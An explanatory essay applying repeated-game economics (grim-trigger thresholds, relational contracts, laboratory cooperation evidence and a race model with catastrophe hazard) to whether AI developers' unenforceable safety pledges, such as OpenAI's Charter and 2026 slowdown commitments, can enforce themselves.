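# When informal safety pledges between AI developers enforce themselves

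## What AI developers promise and why courts cannot enforce it

A safety pledge is an AI developer's stated promise, unenforceable as written by any court or regulator, about how it will test, release or slow down its systems. One of the best known is in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

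OpenAI seems to have dropped its promise to help a rival laboratory before it was tested. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that the company's new statement of principles leaves the promise out. A rival that had counted on this help would have had little basis for a lawsuit, because it had signed nothing with OpenAI and the Charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements". Any penalty would have had to come from rivals, staff, customers or officials putting less weight on OpenAI's next promise. Economists have long studied when the threat of such losses is enough to make parties keep their promises, and their answer depends mostly on what the parties expect from each other in future.

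### Who receives the promise

Developers make some pledges to each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all six signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with the models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The firms' lawyers worked on the agreement's scope, but it is voluntary. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes an agreement that "enables signatories to share", which reads more like a permission than a duty. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works. Outsiders therefore cannot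 tell whether a member that withheld an alarming discovery would have broken the agreement.

Developers make other pledges to governments. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Companies also made commitments to the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024 and in the White House Accord of September 2026. Much less publicly, developers brief agencies on new capabilities in an exchange that the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says may be "informal, ongoing, and shaped by mutual agreement".

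A third group consists of policies that a developer publishes for itself, such as OpenAI's Charter. The developer can rewrite its policy, and some policies contain a release clause, a term that loosens the developer's promise if a rival does not match it. A published policy can still prompt a rival to make a similar promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Neither company had promised the other anything, but each now had some reason to watch whether the other followed through.

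### Vague, hidden or unprovable

Two companies that wanted to put such promises into an enforceable contract would first have trouble with the wording. Under the Charter, a typical trigger for OpenAI's help is a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years, but the Charter doesn't specify whose estimate counts or who decides that a project is "value-aligned". The promises made to the White House in 2023 are also vague. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, and had to write 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own to score the companies. It is hard to imagine what evidence would settle a lawsuit over one of the commitments, "empowering trust and safety teams".

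Even a contract drafted by lawyers, with large sums at stake, can depend on a vague term. For years, a clause between Microsoft and OpenAI provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, a term that specialists use in different ways. Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording over time and noted that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

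A promise to a public authority with legal leverage may be easier to enforce, but only if its wording lets a court tell whether it was broken. In October 2025 the California Attorney General, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), announced concessions that his office had secured after a year and a half of investigation and negotiation. OpenAI was to prioritize safety and remain in California. A judge could easily determine whether the company had left the state, but would find it harder to determine whether it had prioritized safety.

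A clearly worded promise does not help if nobody outside the company can see whether the company keeps it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, stress the gap between the models that firms have deployed and the more capable ones they keep internal, which rivals may not learn about until release. A developer could promise to pause training but continue for months without its rivals knowing. Some secrecy has innocent reasons, and Wang and colleagues note that a company may not disclose how it guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because a description would help thieves.

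People close to a company may also know that it has fallen short of a pledge but be unable to prove it, a difficulty that is especially relevant to informal agreements. Economists call conduct *observable* if the other party can see it and *verifiable* if that party can prove it to a court. Conduct can have either property without the other.

- **Observable and verifiable.** A developer promises to publish a safety report with every new model. Anyone can compare the two dates, including a judge.
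- **Observable but not verifiable.** A developer promises thorough testing. In November 2026 OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its work from within. An assessor with a desk in the building may conclude that a test was a formality squeezed in before a launch. To win a case, somebody would have to show how much testing "thorough" requires, and competent experts could disagree about that in good faith.
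- **Verifiable but not observable.** Rivals cannot see a company's logs of how much computing power a training run used. A court could order the company to hand them over. But that takes a claim that a court will hear in the first place, which a pledge seldom provides.
- **Neither.** What a manager privately believed about a model's safety on the day of its approval leaves no record, and neither a rival nor a judge can recover it.

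A court can enforce a contract only if it can verify the conduct the contract covers, whereas an informal agreement only requires conduct that the parties can observe, because a rival who sees a breach can respond without proving it to anyone. This is the main advantage of informal agreements, and it is lost when the conduct is hidden.

### How manufacturers managed without contract law

Businesses relied on informal promises long before AI companies existed. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) asked how much manufacturers used contract law. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. He used "contract" to mean both careful planning for whatever might go wrong and the use or threat of legal sanctions.

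He found less of both than a lawyer would expect. One large maker of packaging had audited its orders from four years in the 1950s and found that 60 to 75 per cent of them lacked either agreed terms or a binding contract. This left the firm at risk, because it printed each customer's design on the packaging and could not resell it. Seven of the people he interviewed worked for firms that regularly bought or sold under a type of agreement that Wisconsin courts would probably not have enforced. None of them thought this mattered, including three company lawyers who knew about it. Lawsuits were rare. One purchasing agent explained, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." None of the purchasing agents and sales managers he asked had been in a contract case that went through trial.

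These people kept their word mostly because they wanted the next order. A supplier that delivered late could lose the customer, and then other customers, because purchasing agents gossiped at trade associations and country clubs. Some buyers sent suppliers graded report cards. The salesman and the purchasing agent might have known each other for 25 years. Economists later called this kind of arrangement a *relational contract*, an informal agreement that the parties keep because of the value of their future dealings rather than because of the law.

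Macaulay called his study preliminary and warned that his sample might be badly skewed. Even if his findings hold, they apply only in part to AI developers. Most manufactured goods, he wrote, can be tested against the buyer's order, which left little room for honest disagreement. Disputes did arise where specifications were loose. Engineers at one car-parts firm had several times described in detail how a machine was to be built but forgotten to require that it produce any particular result. A promise to "test" a model has the same flaw if it doesn't say what follows from a bad score. The firms he studied could also survive a default, since a careful buyer ordered from two suppliers so that the failure of one would not stop the assembly line. AI developers have no such backup if a broken pledge leads to a catastrophe. Finally, a supplier and its customer each want what the other has to sell,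 whereas rival developers under a safety pledge want restraint and early warning from each other, and each would gain something by receiving these and giving nothing back.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard model of that last problem in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each choose between *racing*, developing capabilities at full speed, and *pacing*, developing them only as fast as safety work advances. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing wins the market from a rival that paces and avoids losing it to one that races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if both had paced. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described their position in much these terms when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that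 each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

An AI race has this shape only if the danger is large enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which two reckless players earned more per round than two careful ones, so without the risk of disaster, recklessness was the better strategy for both. Over the whole game, two careful players could expect 59 points each, and two reckless players could expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Recklessness was therefore worse for the pair only if the risk of disaster exceeded about 13 per cent. Two companies that put the danger below such a threshold have no shared interest in pacing development, so a pledge between them has no such interest to protect, whatever the rest of society may have at stake.

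Where the dilemma is real, repetition can change the outcome. In a *repeated game*, the same parties face the same situation again and again and remember what happened. A developer that considers breaking its pledge must then weigh what it would gain now against what it would lose later. The *reneging temptation* is the immediate gain from breaking its word while the others keep theirs. The later loss depends on the *fallback*, which is what each party gets once cooperation has ended. Between AI developers, the fallback is usually an open race. The *relationship value* is the difference between a party's future payoff if cooperation lasts and its payoff in the fallback. A worse fallback makes the pledge stronger, but a developer that expects to win an open race has little to fear from it.

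Future losses also count for less than present gains, and the *discount factor* measures how much less. A company that values 100 dollars next year the same as 90 dollars today has a discount factor of 0.9. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the relationship will be over by then, for example because one side has gone bankrupt or pulled far ahead, the 100 dollars are worth only 81 today, and the *effective* discount factor is 0.81. *Detection delay*, the time between a breach and the moment when the others can respond, also makes a breach more attractive, because it lengthens the period of gain and postpones the loss. An agreement is *self-enforcing* when every party prefers to keep it at every date, knowing how the others would respond to a breach.

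### From collective action to formal models

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, applied this reasoning to AI companies. They observed that safety work takes time, which is a disadvantage where companies benefit from being first. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators also penalize carelessness, and the paper gives this as the reason drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety. It judges these pressures weaker for AI because buyers cannot assess how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and regulators know too little. This leaves a collective action problem in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each believes it would gain by cutting corners.

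"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" defines cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete over everything else. The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: confidence that the others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a bad outcome for all if everyone cheats. Most of these translate directly into the terms above. The gain from cheating is the reneging temptation, and the gap between the outcome when all cooperate and the outcome when all cheat gives the relationship its value. The paper cites the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop and assist as an example of a step that companies might take to calm a race.

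They based their argument on a game played once, which they said probably made it too pessimistic, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate. They also acknowledged that real companies can cooperate partially or fall short without intending to, and that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They granted that this advantage may not exist, in which case companies would have less reason to race.

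Most formal models of how such restraint could last date from 2026. Earlier mathematical work on AI races, such as a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, had each developer decide only once how much safety to sacrifice. By September 2026 the question had become practical. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a single Saturday. Three days after the endorsements, Yildirim (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

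Fudenberg and Koh published their model later that month. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. Two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, permanent joint pacing cannot hold in the equilibria they focus on, where each firm responds only to the current state of the race. When it is high, pacing can hold and unconditional racing cannot. In between, either pattern sustains itself, so the same two firms in the same circumstances may race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. A pledge without legal force could matter most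 in this middle range, because a believable promise can change what a rival expects.

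## The basic condition: temptation against the value of the relationship

A promise can change what a rival expects only if the developer that made it would later want to keep it. For two developers that have pledged to pace their work, this depends on four payoffs and on how much weight each developer puts on the future. In every quarter of a year a developer either complies with the pledge or breaches it by racing, and its payoff depends on what its rival does at the same time:

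| | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Developer races** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

C is what each developer earns when both comply, and P (for "punishment") is what each earns when both race. T (for "temptation") is what a developer earns by racing alone, and S (for "sucker") is what a developer earns by complying alone. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Their order, with T highest and S lowest, makes each quarter a prisoner's dilemma.

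### Deriving the threshold

Suppose both developers follow the same plan: comply as long as nobody has ever breached, and race forever after any breach. Game theorists call this plan a *grim trigger*. Write δ for the discount factor. If a developer complies while its rival follows the plan, it can expect

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

If it breaches, it earns T once and P in every later quarter:

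T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

It prefers to comply when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sums by (1 − δ) turns the comparison into C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

In the example the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. The same inequality can also be arranged so that the present stands on one side and the future on the other:

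T − C ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (C − P)

The left side is the reneging temptation, which is 2 here. The right side is the relationship value, the sum of the 2 that a developer loses in every later quarter of open racing, discounted to today.

The threat of a permanent race must also be believable, and in this game it is. A developer that expects its rival to race earns 1 by racing and nothing by complying, so it has no reason to comply. No punishment could be harsher, because a developer can always get at least 1 per quarter by racing. If the threat of a permanent race cannot make both developers comply, a shorter or milder punishment cannot either.

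A discount rate of 10 per cent a year gives a discount factor of about 0.976 a quarter. With a 15 per cent chance each quarter that the relationship ends, the effective discount factor, δ, is 0.976 × 0.85, or about 0.83. This is well above 0.5, so the pledge can hold. If whatever follows the end of the relationship counts as zero, complying is worth about 17.6 in today's terms and breaching about 9.9. A breach gains 2 now and loses about 9.8 later.

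Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, write the condition with an interest rate r instead of a discount factor. A party cooperates if r is less than (C − P) / (T − C). In the example, this means less than 100 per cent a quarter. A discount factor of 0.83 corresponds to a rate of about 20 per cent. In their account of life inside firms, payoffs include status and the feeling of making a difference as well as money.

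Two studies provide evidence that people respond to the separate terms of the condition. McMillan and Woodruff studied firms in Vietnam between 1995 and 1997 and found that suppliers let a buyer pay later if there were few similar suppliers within a kilometre. Such a buyer had nowhere convenient to go after a default, so its P was low. In a laboratory experiment by Brown and Serra-Garcia, some borrowers could reinvest money they had failed to repay, which raised T. These borrowers defaulted more often in the early rounds, and the volume of trade fell.

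The base case favours the pledge in two ways. It assumes that a rival discovers every breach by the end of the quarter, although detection may take longer, and that the chance of an ending stays constant, although the horizon may shrink as the race goes on. It also assumes that C exceeds P. The single-round payoffs in the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* don't meet this assumption: 2.4 for recklessness against a careful player, 2 each for mutual recklessness, 1 each for mutual care and 0.6 for care against a reckless player. Game theorists call this order a *Deadlock*. Without the risk of disaster, the formula gives a threshold of 3.5 for these payoffs, which no discount factor can reach because none can exceed 1.

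Fudenberg and Koh derive a similar condition from their model of two AI firms. In the basic version, each firm sees its rival's speed at every moment and can respond at once, so a firm that breaks the pledge earns no extra profit before its rival reacts, and the T term drops out. Joint pacing can then last permanently if and only if each firm earns at least as much from it as from a mutual race. This result requires the danger to be low enough that racing against a racing rival remains worthwhile, since otherwise the threat of an endless race would be empty. Both firms must also earn at least as much from pacing at every level of capability they will reach, not only at the level they have when they make the pledge.

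### Why money changes the test

In 2003 the economist Jonathan Levin published what has become the standard treatment of relational contracts, *Relational Incentive Contracts*. He modelled an employer and a worker whose effort no court can verify. The employer promises a bonus for good work but could refuse to pay it, and either side can walk away. Levin's condition concerns the two parties together. Applied to two developers, A and B, it requires that the sum of their temptations not exceed their discounted joint surplus, meaning what they earn together under the pledge beyond what they would earn together in the fallback:

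(T_A − C_A) + (T_B − C_B) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × [(C_A + C_B) − (P_A + P_B)]

In the example, the two identical developers' temptations add up to 4 and their discounted surpluses to about 19.5. Both totals are double the amounts for one developer, so the joint test gives the same result as the individual one.

The two tests can give different results when the developers differ. Suppose A would earn 2.7 a quarter in an open race, while everything else stays as before. A would then lose only 0.3 a quarter if cooperation collapsed, which is worth about 1.5 today, so it breaches to gain 2. The joint test is still easily met, since the temptations add up to 4 and the discounted surplus is about 11. But most of that surplus belongs to B, which would lose heavily in a race but cannot use that to restrain A.

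B could, however, pay A to stay. Let B hand over 0.5 at the end of every quarter in which both have complied:

| | Gain from a breach now | Discounted loss later | Prefers to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without payments | 2.0 | 1.5 | No |
| B, without payments | 2.0 | 9.8 | Yes |
| A, receiving 0.5 a quarter | 1.5 | 3.9 | Yes |
| B, paying 0.5 a quarter | 2.5 | 7.3 | Yes |

The payment leaves both totals unchanged. It shifts some of A's temptation to B, which can bear it, and gives A the larger stake in the relationship that it needs by reducing B's. B also has reason to pay when the time comes, because it would lose 7.3 by withholding 0.5. Levin could look only at the sum because wages and bonuses in his setting move value between the parties without loss, so it doesn't matter which of them has the surplus at the outset.

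Rival AI developers seldom have a way to pay one another, and competition law restricts such payments. Without payments, or a substitute such as access to computing power, each developer must value the continuing relationship more than what it could gain by breaking the pledge. Whether the pledge lasts therefore depends on the developer with the least to lose, and a pledge that would benefit the industry as a whole may still fail.

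### The self-enforcing range

A pledge that passes the test today may fail it next year, since every quantity in the test can change. Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, used the term *self-enforcing range* for the conditions under which both parties still prefer to keep their agreement. They stay within that range because of their "private enforcement capital", roughly what each would lose if the other ended the relationship. Klein assumed that businesses have only a limited amount of this capital and use courts to reduce how much they need. A term that a court can enforce removes some ways of cheating, so the threat of ending the relationship has to deter only the rest.

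For the two identical developers, the pledge holds over a wide range of payoffs. With δ at 0.83, it holds until T rises from 5 to about 12.8, or until the payoff from an open race rises from 1 to about 2.6. Within those limits, the temptation could triple without any visible change in either developer's conduct. Past either limit, a developer that had complied for years would breach at the first opportunity, even if it were as honest and patient as before.

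Klein's best-known case is a contract under which Fisher Body supplied car bodies to General Motors. *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* reports that the arrangement worked well for more than five years, until GM's demand for bodies rose unexpectedly and dramatically. The contract obliged GM to buy from Fisher at cost plus a margin, and Fisher increased its short-term profit by not investing in a plant that GM required near its works in Flint, Michigan. The enforceable part of the contract made matters worse because it kept GM from buying elsewhere. GM solved the problem by buying Fisher, with a side payment. Other economists, including Ronald Coase, have disputed that Fisher exploited GM, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as proof.

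Broader evidence comes from the oil industry. Guriev and colleagues, whose study Gibbons and Henderson summarize, counted 98 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil assets across 161 countries between 1960 and 2006. Governments were more likely to seize assets when the oil price was high, which made seizure more profitable, and when their country's political institutions were weak, which probably made the consequences milder. The study controlled for lasting differences between countries, so the pattern doesn't just reflect some governments respecting property more than others.

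Parties can foresee a shock of this kind and still make the agreement. Gibbons and Henderson describe a relationship in which the temptation may jump permanently at some unknown date. If the parties are patient enough, they can rationally cooperate until the jump, even though both know that cooperation will end then. Parties can also plan to relax the agreement when temptation is high. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model of cartels, firms charge the full monopoly price when demand is low but settle for a smaller markup in a boom, when undercutting the others would be most profitable. Rotemberg and Saloner found that profit margins in a variety of industries did narrow in booms. AI developers might likewise agree in advance on a looser standard for the months after a breakthrough, because a weak pledge that holds during those months would restrain them more than a strict one that collapses.

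A record of compliance is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Three years of compliance show that the temptation to break the pledge stayed below the limit in those years, but little about where the limit is or what either developer would do if a new training method suddenly made being first far more profitable.

### Racing remains an equilibrium

The developers may still race even when the condition holds comfortably. An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which no party can do better by changing only its own conduct. At δ = 0.83, the grim trigger is an equilibrium of the example. Racing in every quarter whatever happens is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to race forever can only lose by complying. There are many others, including some in which the two developers race for a year and then start pacing. The condition therefore determines whether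 a pledge can hold, but if it can, the condition doesn't predict what the developers will do.

Economists have often filled this gap by assuming that the parties will settle on an equilibrium that is best for them. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) tested that assumption against pooled data from 15 experimental papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factors, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Pairs of subjects played a prisoner's dilemma for money, with a known chance after every round that the game would continue, which serves as δ. When a game ended, the subjects began a new one, usually with someone else. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from papers by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but the main results also held in the other researchers' data.

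The survey expresses the condition with two numbers, both measured as multiples of C − P. The extra gain from breaching alone is g, and the loss from complying alone is ℓ. In the running example, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. The threshold becomes g / (1 + g), which is again 0.5. It does not depend on ℓ because the calculation assumes that the rival is sure to comply at first.

A developer that doubts its rival will care about ℓ. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to race from the start. If it follows the grim trigger itself, it gets the full value of cooperation half the time and loses a quarter as the sucker the other half. Working through the sums as before, following the grim trigger is the better choice only if

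δ ≥ 1 − (C − P) / (T − S)

In that case, game theorists call cooperation *risk dominant*. In the example, this stricter threshold is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. At a discount factor of 0.55, the two developers could sustain a pledge if each fully trusted the other to start cooperating, but neither should start if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will.

Dal Bó and Fréchette compared how often subjects cooperated in the opening round on either side of both thresholds:

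| Share cooperating in the opening round | 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The evidence supports the basic condition as a necessary one. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment by the same two economists, found that subjects gave up on cooperation with experience where it could not be an equilibrium. But the condition is a poor predictor of success. Even after 14 games of practice, almost half the subjects opened with a breach where cooperation could have lasted. The stricter threshold predicts success only somewhat better.

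Cooperation depended on how far a game lay above the threshold. Two of the experiments used a discount factor of 0.875, and cooperation was risk dominant in both. By the seventh game, 86 per cent of subjects opened by cooperating in the first experiment, but no more than 35 per cent did in the second. The temptation g was similar, at one third and one half respectively. But ℓ rose from one third in the first to 3.5 in the second, so the loss from cooperating with a partner who defected was about ten times as large.

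Dal Bó and Fréchette capture this by calculating the smallest probability of finding a cooperative partner at which cooperating becomes worthwhile. This threshold is about 5 and 35 per cent for the two experiments just mentioned, and about 11 per cent for the running example at δ = 0.83. A developer in that position should start by complying even if it thinks its rival will probably race, because it risks losing 1 in the first quarter for a gain of almost 8 over the whole relationship. Cooperation in the laboratory was high only where the threshold was low, so conditions in the base case favour cooperation.

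These numbers may not carry over to AI companies, because the subjects learned over many games. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent increased cooperation by only 13 percentage points in the first game, but by 61 points in the fifteenth. Developers get no practice rounds, so the first column of the table, where the differences are smallest, may best resemble their situation. However, subjects did behave much as the theory of threats requires. Very few cooperated unconditionally, and three strategies accounted for most of the play: always breaching, the grim trigger, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

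Most of these subjects had to guess what their partners intended, whereas developers can talk to each other, including through public pledges. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) reports a repeated game in which cooperation was possible but fewer than 1 per cent of subjects sustained it. When subjects could exchange messages freely before the first round, 95 per cent began by cooperating and 80 per cent continued. The messages were not binding, but they worked because each player already had reason to cooperate with a partner who would do the same, and lacked only confidence that the partner would. When the discount factor was lowered until cooperation was only just an equilibrium, messages made no lasting difference. On this evidence, the public endorsements of a slower pace in September 2026 could matter a great deal if the basic condition holds by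 a wide margin, and hardly at all if it does not.

Vespa and colleagues also varied group size and found, as their model predicted, that larger groups cooperated less. In the running example, if there are four developers with the same payoffs as before and a single racer is enough to spoil the pledge for the others, each developer must believe there is at least an 11 per cent chance that all three rivals will comply before it is willing to comply itself. If it judges the rivals independently, it must put the chance for each at almost 50 per cent. With six developers, that figure rises to about 65 per cent.

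### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

All of this assumes that both developers can recognize a breach. Gibbons and Henderson think this may be "a heroic assumption", especially at the start of a relationship. They distinguish *credibility*, whether the other party believes a promise, from *clarity*, whether the other party understands the promise in the same way. The threshold addresses credibility, but no discount factor is high enough to solve a problem of clarity.

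Their example of a failure is the bank CS First Boston. After Credit Suisse took control of the American investment bank First Boston, the whole industry had two poor years, and bonuses were low everywhere. In the third year the bank did better than before but worse than its competitors. Credit Suisse paid higher bonuses than in the previous years but lower ones than rival firms, and many prominent bankers left. The American bankers believed that the agreed policy had always been to match the market, while the Swiss believed it had been to pay for performance. Nobody had noticed the disagreement earlier because both policies had led to the same bonuses in the first two years.

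Two AI developers that promise to "pace" their work could easily understand the promise differently. One may take it to cover the models it releases, and the other the models it trains. As long as neither has an internal model much stronger than its released ones, they behave alike and each is satisfied with the other. If the first then trains a far more capable model for internal use only, it will consider itself in full compliance, but its rival will think it has broken the pledge.

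A grim trigger makes such a misreading damaging. Suppose each quarter brings a one-in-ten chance that an innocent act looks like a breach and sets off the race. In the running example, this lowers the effective discount factor from 0.83 to about 0.75. The pledge can still hold, but its value to each developer drops from 17.6 to 13.8 because the race will probably start sooner, without a real breach.

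Long experience of each other helps less than one might expect. Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker in Cleveland, had for decades paid its workers a discretionary bonus that on average about equalled their regular piece-rate pay. Everyone agreed that it should be "fair". Then the company expanded abroad and lost so heavily there that it was in the red overall, even though the Cleveland workers had just produced record earnings. It was now unclear whose profits a fair bonus should reflect. Lincoln borrowed money to pay the bonus on Cleveland's results, whereas Credit Suisse had held to its own reading. Gibbons and Henderson do not claim to know why the two cases ended differently, but Lincoln's management accepted a large and visible cost to honour the agreement as its workers understood it.

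Gibbons and Henderson write that the parties to a relational contract need to understand each other's options as well as their own duties. A developer must have some idea of how its rival could cheat, how much the rival would gain, and what response the rival expects. If the pledge works, neither side cheats, so both have to infer these things without observing them. Even people with identical interests take time to reach an understanding. In two experiments that Gibbons and Henderson describe, pairs of players earned money only if they developed a common code for their messages, and different pairs took different lengths of time and ended up with different codes. Those players had no reason to mislead each other, but a developer under a vaguely worded pledge does. It can take part of the gain from a breach and describe what it did as compliance, and its rival then has to decide whether the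 breach was a misunderstanding or cheating.

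## How racing pressure and shared catastrophe risk change the temptation

A developer's gain from breaking a pledge depends on what it could win by racing alone. In the running example that prize, T, was 5. Suppose a breakthrough raises it to 9 and leaves the other payoffs as they were. The threshold (T − C) / (T − P) rises from 0.5 to 6/8, or 0.75. Two developers with an effective discount factor of 0.83 would still keep their pledge, but by a much smaller margin. A breach would now gain 6 instead of 2, against the same later loss of 9.8.

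Investors and governments push T up. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to AI by July 2026, and laboratories and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. A company about to sell shares also has an unusually strong reason to be ahead in a particular quarter. The Associated Press reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI had put its own off for the year while it worked on safety.

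The simple game leaves out the risk that a developer that races will cause a catastrophe that ruins it along with everyone else. If each quarter in which anyone races carries a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits, the open race that follows a breach is worth about 3.0 today instead of 4.9. At T = 9, a breach is then worth 12.0 instead of 13.9, while complying is still worth 17.6. The highest T at which the pledge holds rises from 12.8 to 14.7.

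This protection is limited because a developer that counts only its own profits cannot lose more than the profits it expected to make. Even if a breach were certain to end in catastrophe after one quarter, breaching would still be worthwhile for such a developer if T were above 17.6.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

A fixed one-in-ten chance is crude, since the danger presumably depends on how far capabilities have run ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh model a race with this dependence. Each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the running total of its speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, and neither firm can speed it up. The hazard is zero until the more capable firm passes the threshold. After that,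 it stays constant or rises as the gap between capability and the threshold grows. A pause does not end the hazard immediately, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up.

Until a catastrophe, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB). Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. The firms discount the future at a rate r and care about a catastrophe only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

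Start both firms level, exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g without risk and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). Per unit of initial profit, this is worth

1 / [r − g(α − β)]

If they race, profits grow at the full rate α − β until disaster strikes. Write λ for the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing one. Racing is then worth

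1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Below this cutoff, no pledge of permanent pacing can hold, because a firm that races forever gets at least the payoff from a joint race, whatever its rival does. The racing firm sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and a slower rival can't reduce its profits.

A second cutoff determines whether racing is the best reply to a rival that will never slow down. If a firm with a small lead at the threshold drops to speed g, it is safe until the rival catches up, but it gives up growth in its own profits at the rate (1 − g)α. Slowing down is worthwhile only if λ exceeds this rate. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, which is what a firm gets back when its rival slows down too.

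| Effective hazard λ | Can both firms race forever? | Can both firms pace forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

One of the paper's numerical cases has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, steeply enough to give λ = 0.9. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. Each firm would be 16 per cent better off if both paced, but racing is also stable. A firm with a small lead that slows until a racing rival has caught up, and then races itself, earns 0.340, slightly less than it would earn by racing at once, so neither firm will slow first unless it believes the other will follow.

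The cutoffs in this case are a sixth and a third of the discount rate. For a firm that discounts its profits by 10 per cent a year, they would be hazards of about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent a year. These figures depend on invented values of α and β, so they show only the rough scale.

A larger α has the same effect in this model as a larger T in the simple game. With α at 3, the cutoffs rise to 1 and 1.5, so at a constant hazard of 0.9, where a pledge was previously possible, the firms can now only race. A larger β has the opposite effect. If each firm loses more from its rival's progress, the first cutoff falls and the second stays the same. An open race becomes worse for both firms, as it does with a lower P in the simple game, so they have more to lose if the pledge fails.

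### Patience, safety research and the threat of endless racing

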